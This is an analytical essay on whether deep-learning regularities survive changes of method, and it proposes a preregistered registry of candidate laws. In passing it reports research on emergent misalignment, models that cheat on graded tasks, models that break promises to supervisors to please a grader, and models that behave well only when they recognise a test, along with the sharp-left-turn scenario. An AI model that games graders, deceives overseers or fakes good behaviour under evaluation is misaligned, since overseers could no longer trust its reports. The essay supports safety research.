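A line through models' accuracies shows how often they are wrong, but Steinhardt also made a claim about the kinds of mistakes they make. He expected a proficient network to generalise in one of a few plausible ways. For example, a model trained only on American streets might ignore the text on a French sign or treat the sign as a similar American one, but it wouldn't respond at random.

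Two well-known failures fit this description. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when they moved the coin. Another program, meant to detect pneumonia, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both networks learned a sensible rule that matched the training data but was wrong. Steinhardt could fairly reply that a coin that never moves doesn't meet his condition about diverse data, since he stated that condition in advance.

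His optimism rests on an argument about information. If a network is choosing among 16 equally likely generalisations, four yes-or-no facts are enough to single one out, so even weak evidence about what people want should rule out many of them. The argument's weakness is that some evidence doesn't distinguish between the candidates at all. For example, ten million levels with the coin on the right contain no information about whether to prefer the coin or the right-hand side.

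### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In some other models the rate reached 50%. Few people had expected this generalisation, which the group called emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

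This can be read as supporting Steinhardt. The model moved towards something like a malicious character rather than becoming random, and such a character is a simple, recognisable explanation of why an assistant would hide flaws in its code. Later work suggests that this character is easy to locate. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found similar directions in the activations of models they had trained on different kinds of bad advice. A group at OpenAI reversed the effect with a few hundred harmless examples, as one would expect if weak signals are enough to choose between a few options.

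Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into its usual reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations. Training on health conversations alone reduced cheating and deception in other areas, and training without any health or science data still improved health scores.

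The case against Steinhardt is that weak signals also push models in directions nobody intended, and that researchers couldn't predict how far the change would spread. Training on dishonest code changed one model's behaviour almost everywhere, but training on dishonest problem-solving changed another's mainly where it could earn a grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the second result, from an August 2026 experiment at Anthropic. Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed tasks they could find, which rewarded cheating. It habitually cheated on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading. For instance, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would receive a grade and made the grader clearly visible.

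Astral Codex Ten suggests that the second model may have treated cheating as acceptable in training, much as the security class made insecure code acceptable. This is plausible, but someone could have explained the opposite results equally well. The two experiments support the claim that generalisations are few and coherent. However, they count against the rating of 8 as a forecast, because a short list of possible outcomes is of limited use if nobody can tell which one a given kind of training will produce. A proper test would be to write down the list first, then count how much of the new behaviour falls outside it.

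### Models that side with their grader

Steinhardt worried in 2022 that a model trained on human feedback might learn to fool people rather than do what they want. He thought that doing what people want was a simple enough generalisation for a modest amount of extra evidence to single it out, but he expected that evidence to come from interpretability tools, since a deceptive model could pass any direct check of its outputs. Reinforcement learning now often uses an automatic grader, and a model that tries to get a high score from the grader behaves just like one that tries to do the task, as long as the grader is right.

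Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, which implied that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If f is the style in question,

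grader gap = (share of answers with f when the grader prefers f) − (share with f when users prefer f)

The gap is large and positive for a model that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows users. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Changing only the model's belief about the grader would have made the result ambiguous, since a helpful model might infer that users want the same thing.

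The group applied this to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finished tasks rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later.

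The increase was smaller and inconsistent on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users still seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The gap was much larger in a model that another group had trained to cheat than in the original (86 points against 33), as it should be if the measure is valid. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The claim that reinforcement learning makes models side with their grader is therefore a candidate law with one strong case and one failed replication.

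### Why a trait spreads

Some recent theory tries to explain which traits reinforcement learning will favour. Soubki and colleagues borrow an equation from evolutionary biology, where George Price used it to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer itself, the average level T changes by

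ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. If a step makes each of these 10% more likely and every other answer 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and flattery rises from 50% to 55%. The reward need not mention flattery at all. It is enough that flattering answers happen to score well.

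They tested this on a half-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice sums. Each question came with a user's hint, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation matched the change closely, but it could hardly have failed, because it follows from the definition of an average and uses the probabilities from after the step. In Beatty's terms, it belongs to mathematics. It explains how a trait spread but doesn't predict which traits will spread.

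Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, comes closer to a forecast. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. (An environment is a type of task together with its grader.) For example, if a run makes 10,000 updates in one environment, a trick that works only there can benefit from all of them. If those updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can benefit from only about 100, while a habit that helps everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same point qualitatively.

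An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, works through the competition. If a model seeks reward in a share p of its attempts, its average reward in one environment is

pS + (1 − p)K

where S is its average score when it reasons about the reward and K its score when it relies on local skill. If S is larger than K, training raises p. But K also improves with practice, and if it catches up soon enough, reward-seeking stays rare. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed in order to win, and the relation was close to a power law. The model assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that practice at one approach never helps the other. A commenter raised a deeper problem: arithmetic also transfers between environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. More variety might therefore mainly strengthen ordinary, useful skills.

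### What would test the prediction

Testing the prediction requires an experiment that changes only the variety of training environments. Researchers could train copies of one base model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, keeping the number of updates, the average difficulty and the share of graders that a model can cheat constant. They would repeat each run from several random starts and measure the grader gap on tasks outside the training set. If the prediction is right, the grader gap should grow with the number of environments, while gaps between other authorities should not. If the grader gap stayed flat, or if every authority gained equally, the prediction would be wrong for that kind of model.

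A second set of runs, using graders that accept only what the developers intended, would address the commenter's point. If ordinary skill scores as well in those runs as thinking about the grader does, variety should strengthen the skill without changing the gap. The Olmo result can't settle this, because it compares a model before and after one training programme. Supporters could explain that result by saying the programme was too narrow to produce the effect, but only if someone had measured its variety and said beforehand how much was needed.

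### Which claims held

| Claim | Outcome | Wording that fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every useful image classifier has adversarial examples | Survived | Unchanged |
| Pretrained networks need far fewer labels than untrained ones | Survived | Unchanged |
| Adversarial examples affect models of every kind | Survived after rewording | For language models, the term has to include long, strange prompts |
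| Adversarial training is the main remedy everywhere | Survived after rewording | Training on attacks helps, either in the model or in a separate filter |
| More unlabelled data reduces the labels needed | Survived after rewording | Usually, if the data suits the task and pretraining does not go on too long |
| Accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data | Survived after rewording | Within one training method, and on average over a test set |
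| Proficient models choose among a few plausible generalisations | Survived after rewording | The few include pleasing the grader and adopting a malicious character |
| Attackers can overturn half of any good image classifier's answers | Failed | – |
| Models generalise about 8 parts in 10 as intended | Failed as a general forecast | – |
| Training on a narrow task changes behaviour only on that task | Failed | – |

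Inverse scaling also counts as a failure, because larger models reversed it on most of the contest's tasks. The verdict on the rating of 8 is the most debatable, because Steinhardt called it fuzzy and gave no way to measure it. A defender could average over everything people ask of a model, most of which goes as intended, and get a higher number.

The limits on the five reworded claims were set after the failures, so these claims are new candidate laws, and the next change of method will be their first real test.

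## How a track record would settle the question

The reworded claims can be tested fairly at the next change of method only if someone writes them down beforehand. Steinhardt's 2022 proposal for such a test doesn't specify which regularities count, how many have to last or who decides. A track record, which is a tally of predictions registered before a phase transition and scored after it, would settle those points in advance.

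### What an entry has to fix

Each entry would state one candidate law in a form that meets the five conditions. The margin of error needs a number. According to *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022), researchers who score predictions generally give only a direction, and a claim such as "the score will rise" has a fair chance of being right by luck. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), which studies networks of language models that try to work out the truth together, makes a more precise prediction. Before the main experiment, the researchers wrote down that the transition would come at 0.435, give or take 0.03.

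It is hard to choose a margin of error that reflects a forecast's real uncertainty. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested the usual confidence intervals on simulated scaling data and found them too narrow for forecasts beyond the compute of the fitted runs. If a registered forecast uses such an interval, a sound law may fail its test simply because the margin is too small.

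The entry also has to define its phase transition by something outsiders can observe. For a sudden change in training, this could be the first step at which a network that has long been perfect on its training examples passes 50% accuracy on new ones. For a jump with scale, it could be the smallest model that beats chance by ten points on a named test. A change of method is harder to define, but "the first open model whose developer used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining" would work. Nobody will foresee every transition, so a panel could also declare one afterwards, as long as its members decide without seeing how any law has performed.

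People who neither proposed the law nor trained the model should take the measurements. They should set the procedure in advance, in more detail than seems necessary. For example, the plan for the last of the four language-model studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) names the graphics card and its driver, allows one change of both before the replication starts, and requires the work to stop if either changes after that.

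A registry also needs a control group, because precise claims fail even when nothing has changed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, recorded 13 claims before running its final test once. Each claim had a range for the result and the wording to use if it failed. Nine of the 13 came out as specified, although no phase transition lay between the development data and the test data. If almost a third of precise claims can fail on an ordinary retest, a two-thirds survival rate after a transition may not mean that the transition broke any laws. Each law should therefore get two retests, one on new models of the old kind and one on models from after the transition.

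Finally, every entry gets a score by a fixed date, including those whose authors have moved on and those that nobody cites any more. Shi and colleagues did this within a single paper, with a table listing each preregistered prediction and its outcome. When a clear trend missed its threshold, they reported both the miss and the size of the trend. Reporting both is worth copying because a near miss and a complete reversal both count as failures but call for different corrections.

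### Lessons from other fields

In medicine, registration seems to have changed trial results. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large trials that one US institute had funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. A benefit was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

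Parapsychology is a useful check because most scientists doubt that its effects exist, so a better procedure should find fewer of them. *Study preregistration*, an analysis of a registry that the Koestler Parapsychology Unit opened in 2012, reports that an early form of registered report in that field contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles did. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the experiment, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* credits Chris Chambers with proposing this model for psychology in 2013.

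Replication projects show why someone has to choose the claims by a rule. In 2015 a group of 270 researchers reported their attempt to repeat 100 psychology experiments from three journals. A statistically significant effect appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. If the group had repeated only the experiments that people still talked about, nobody could have used the 36% to judge those journals. A later project repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and had researchers bet on the outcomes first. The bettors expected 63% to replicate, and 62% did. A registry might use a betting market like this to learn which candidate laws the field already distrusts.

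Forecasting tournaments contribute a way of scoring. A forecaster attaches a probability p to an event, and the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Saying 90% costs 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. On average, a forecaster does best by stating the probability he or she really believes.

Steinhardt ran such a tournament in 2021, asking professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks a year ahead. On competition mathematics they expected about 13%, and the best model reached 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 67.5%. They were slightly too optimistic about accuracy under adversarial attack. In a later round, experts who gave formal predictions for a small reward did better than experts had done in casual conversation the year before. Steinhardt attributed this partly to effort, but noted that experts who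 volunteer a forecast may also be the most likely to be right.

Even if Steinhardt and his critics all had perfect memories, outsiders would need a dated text to check them against, and a registry of laws would provide one. Registration is also commonly defended as a protection against hindsight bias, researchers' tendency to find their results obvious once they know them. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that Hartmut Blank and colleagues think the open science movement has taken this protection for granted, but the case for a registry of laws doesn't depend on it.

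### What machine learning has tried

In machine learning, preregistration is still mostly done paper by paper. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposes questions that language processing researchers could answer before a study, and argues for registered reports. The NeurIPS conference hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that machine learning researchers can search over hyperparameters until they get the result they want. One remedy is to register the tuning procedure instead of the settings. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), machine learning researchers tried a preregistration template on a sample task. Without it, several might have reported biased estimates of their models' accuracy.

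The closest thing to a track record comes from Marin, a project that David Hall and Percy Liang began at Stanford in 2024 to train language models in public. Before each big run, Marin publishes a forecast of the result, and anyone can watch the loss during training. Marin's model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes the best result so far. The team predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using runs with about 300 times less compute. If loss falls with an exponent of 0.05, a 300-fold increase in compute lowers it by about 25%, so the error was much smaller than the change.

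This forecast may also have spanned a sudden jump in test accuracy as scale increased. According to the card, accuracy on standard tests stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations. A 300th of the big run's 10²³ operations is about 3 × 10²⁰, which would put the runs behind the forecast below that level and the big run far above it. But nobody had chosen the jump in advance as a test of the forecast, and there was no particular reason to expect the trend in loss to break there.

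Marin then changed the architecture. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters came within 1% of its preregistered loss. At the same exponent, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about 20% of the compute. The new design was several times as efficient as the old one, so the old constants would have been wrong for it. As in reinforcement learning, fitting small runs and extrapolating still worked, but only with newly fitted numbers.

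Marin's largest forecast is less useful as a test. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) publicly predicts the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, but calls the prediction a lower bound on performance because the team planned to improve the model during the run. Any score better than predicted would therefore count as a success, however far off the forecast was. The team updated the data mix and extended the context length twice during the run, which ended on 5 November, as marked on the loss curve in Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026).

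Dial also acknowledges being cautious. Two earlier mixture-of-experts runs had been stable and close to their targets, so a very different design needed a larger advantage to justify giving up that evidence. This is good engineering, but it means that most forecasts are made where they are easiest to get right. Marin also keeps a public list of experiments with their conclusions, titled *Selected Experiment Reports*, but a registry would have to include every experiment.

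Each of these predictions concerns one project or one paper. Nobody seems to run a registry where many groups submit candidate laws to be tested when the same named phase transition occurs.

### Ten laws and two views

Suppose such a registry holds ten candidate laws when a phase transition arrives. One camp believes that findings generalise and gives each law a 90% chance of surviving. The rival camp gives each 50%. If the laws are independent, so that the fate of one carries no information about the others, s particular laws survive and the rest fail with probability

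0.9^s × 0.1^(10−s)

on the first view and 0.5¹⁰ on the second. The ratio of the two is

1.8^s × 0.2^(10−s)

Each survivor multiplies the odds on the first view by 1.8, and each failure divides them by 5. Failures count for more because the first camp made the bolder claim. With eight survivors and two failures, the ratio is 110 × 0.04, or about 4.4 to 1 in favour of the first view. With five of each, it is 18.9 × 0.00032, or about 165 to 1 in favour of the second.

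After eight survivors, someone who began undecided would give the first view an 82% probability, while someone who began at 10 to 1 against it would still be at about 2.3 to 1 against. The ratio also compares only the views that people registered. A third camp that had said 70% would have given eight survivors 1.2 times the probability that the first camp did.

### When laws share a cause

Real candidate laws are not independent. Several in the registry might all depend on pretraining loss falling as a power law, and others might depend on most models learning from similar text. Suppose the ten laws form groups of four, three, two and one, and each group survives or fails as a whole. If eight laws survive, the group of two must have failed and the other three groups held. That counts as three successes and one failure, so the ratio is 1.8³ × 0.2, or about 1.2 to 1. If five laws survive, two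 groups held and two failed, which gives 7.7 to 1 for the rival view, compared with 165 to 1 if the laws were independent.

| Laws that survive | Independent laws | Four groups with shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 357 to 1 for the 90% view | 10 to 1 for the 90% view |
| 9 | 40 to 1 for the 90% view | 1.2 to 1 for the 90% view |
| 8 | 4.4 to 1 for the 90% view | 1.2 to 1 for the 90% view |
| 7 | 2.0 to 1 for the 50% view | 1.5 to 1 for the 50% view |
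| 6 | 18 to 1 for the 50% view | 1.5 to 1 for the 50% view |
| 5 | 165 to 1 for the 50% view | 7.7 to 1 for the 50% view |

In the extreme case, all ten laws survive or fail together, so the survival of all ten favours the first view by only 1.8 to 1, the same as the survival of one. The laws would then have to survive six transitions in a row for the odds to pass 20 to 1. Steinhardt's four historical examples spanned about 26 years, although he thought such transitions were becoming more frequent.

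Adding more laws of the same kind is a poor way to strengthen the record. A better way is to ask each author which assumption, if false, would make their law fail, and then choose laws that depend on different assumptions. Researchers can also produce hundreds of transitions with little compute by training small networks that grok. This solves the shortage of sudden changes in training, but does little for changes of method, which are rare and matter most for safety.

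### How a record can mislead

Without a registry, researchers judge by the findings they remember. Suppose 40 candidate laws were proposed before a transition and 20 survived it. If later papers mention 18 of the survivors but only 4 of the failures, a reader will count 18 successes out of 22 and conclude that 82% of findings generalise, when the true figure is 50%. The table of Steinhardt's 2022 predictions and related claims has the same weakness, because it includes only claims prominent enough to follow up.

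Rewording a law after it fails has a similar effect, so the registry should close the old entry as a failure and open a new one for the new wording, with no credit for anything that happened before. μP would then have several entries, one for each added correction, and the latest would have a short record.

Claims that can't fail inflate the total too. If four of the ten laws in the example are so vague that they were bound to survive, excluding them reduces the score from eight out of ten to four out of six. The evidence, which had favoured the first view by 4.4 to 1, then counts against it by 2.4 to 1. A simple safeguard is to register a crude baseline prediction alongside each law, such as "nothing will change" or "last year's trend will continue", and give the law credit only if it predicts better than the baseline.

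Transitions are easiest to identify in hindsight, when analysts can be tempted to draw the boundary where a favoured law did well. Even the move to reasoning models has no clear boundary. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers began to use more compute at run time, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning, but not always in the same models. A law about reinforcement learning could pass or fail depending on which of these changes an analyst picks as the transition.

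Much of the relevant data is secret. When OpenAI published its loss record, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (recounted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Nobody outside the company could have registered such a prediction, because the scale was not public. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

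A company can register a prediction while keeping it secret by publishing only a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. Once the secret no longer matters, the company releases the file and anyone can check that it matches. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* used hashes, but kept them in its own repository. An outside registry would add a trustworthy date. It would also have to count every prediction that a company never reveals as a failure, since otherwise a company could file a hundred and reveal only the ten that came true. A company could still run the experiment first and register the answer, so the best entries concern models that nobody has trained yet.

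### The sharp left turn

This all assumes that past transitions are a guide to the next one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that the most important transition will be different. He expects that AI systems will at some point become capable across many fields quite suddenly, and that the methods that had kept them aligned will stop working at the same time. He calls this the sharp left turn. The essay *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* summarises the idea as a failure of shallow motivational habits that made a system behave well only while it was less capable.

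If Soares is right, a long list of survivors could reassure people about the wrong thing. Suppose the record shows convincingly that 90% of laws survive ordinary transitions, but only 20% would survive a sharp left turn. If there is an even chance that the next transition is of the second kind, the expected survival rate is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

More entries in the track record make us more certain of the 0.9. They don't help us estimate the 0.2, and they help little in judging whether the chance of a sharp left turn is 50% or 5%. This is Goodman's riddle again, because "laws hold" and "laws hold until the sharp left turn" fit every transition so far equally well.

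A capable system might also corrupt the record. If a model recognises a test and behaves well for its duration, measurers will record that a law survived when it failed. A model has much more control over its answers to questions about its goals than over the sharpness of its loss during pretraining. Unfortunately, the laws whose results are hardest to fake are also the least informative about whether a system is safe. One safeguard is for a separate team to train a hidden preference into some of the models, as Højmark's group did to check its own method. The registry would then discount behavioural entries from any measurers who failed to find it.

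Steinhardt's reply is to keep training from ever producing a system that can defeat measurement. Predictions would then matter most for the earlier transitions, where measurement still works and researchers can build a track record. But this helps only if researchers can tell when training is close to producing such a system, and no candidate law yet predicts when that will happen.

He also thinks safety needs conceptual arguments as well as experiments. He values regularities because they give structure to a problem, and he estimates that they often turn an intractable problem into one that takes "only" 300,000 hours of work, or four research groups working full-time for five years.

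### Is a science of deep learning the better bet?

The essay on the sharp left turn treats Soares's scenario as possible but relatively unlikely, and asks what kind of research would help if it happened. Every approach has to assume something about future systems. Stronger assumptions make it easier to get results, but the results are worthless if the assumptions are false. Trial-and-error work on today's chatbots assumes that later systems will resemble them closely. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, assumes little more than that future systems will pursue goals. According to the essay, agent foundations has helped to frame the problem but has made little progress on solving it.

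A science of deep learning falls between the two, because it assumes only that future systems will be neural networks. If they are, general facts about how networks learn could still apply to them even when a particular safety technique doesn't. The essay's best example is the quantization model from Max Tegmark's research group. In this model, networks learn a series of separate skills, starting with those that reduce the loss most. If a small, simple core of general intelligence existed, it would be so useful that a network would learn it early. A sudden leap late in training would therefore be unlikely.

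This shows how a finding about training could bear on Soares's claim, but the inference has gaps. A network can learn a useful skill late if that skill depends on many others it has to learn first. The quantization model also concerns the loss in ordinary training, whereas developers now add long periods of reinforcement learning, which can make different skills useful. The essay presents the model as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence.

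One commenter attacked the central assumption, arguing that neural networks might become capable enough to design successors that run on hand-written search or some other method entirely. Human values would then have to survive that second transition too, and a science of neural networks would not help. Another commenter complained that nobody, including Soares, has described the sharp left turn clearly enough to tell whether a piece of research addresses it.

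The first comment identifies a real limit, and a registry should restrict the domain of every entry to neural networks. But this doesn't show that agent foundations is a better use of research effort, since a theory that covers every possible system is useful only if someone can complete it. The essay has the stronger case on tractability. Experiments on networks have already refuted some specific claims and confirmed others, and if networks build their own successors, people will need to understand those networks first.

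### What would change minds

The complaint about vagueness suggests a way to test Soares's view in the registry. His view implies that abilities carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does. If so, laws about what models can do should survive transitions more often than laws about what models try to do, even in transitions milder than the one he fears. The registry could score the two kinds separately. If nine of ten laws about ability survived but only five of ten about behaviour, that would be only a hint in his favour. If both kinds were equally likely to survive, and 14 laws survived overall, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 7% of the time. The same proportions with 20 laws of each kind would be hard to dismiss.

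Sceptics should move towards Steinhardt's view if several groups' numerical predictions about behaviours with different underlying causes held up through two or three changes of method about as often as they do in ordinary retests. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers taking the measurements had also found preferences that others had hidden in the models. Soares could still argue that the decisive transition is yet to come, but he would have to explain why the gap between ability and behaviour had shown no sign of its approach.

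Steinhardt's supporters should weaken their claim if the failures clustered, with most laws holding through one transition and most failing at the next. The average survival rate might still be fairly high, but it would be useless for planning because nobody could tell which kind of transition was coming. His supporters should also worry if laws about behaviour failed with no warning from any other measurement.

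Another accurate forecast of pretraining loss from smaller runs of the same recipe should change neither side's view, since both expect it. Nor should a surprising new ability in a model that reaches the loss in Pachocki's forecast, because the forecast doesn't specify any abilities. A year without a disaster is also weak evidence, because Soares expects ordinary progress until the turn. Good behaviour in a test doesn't favour either side if the model shows signs of knowing it is being tested, since both would predict it.
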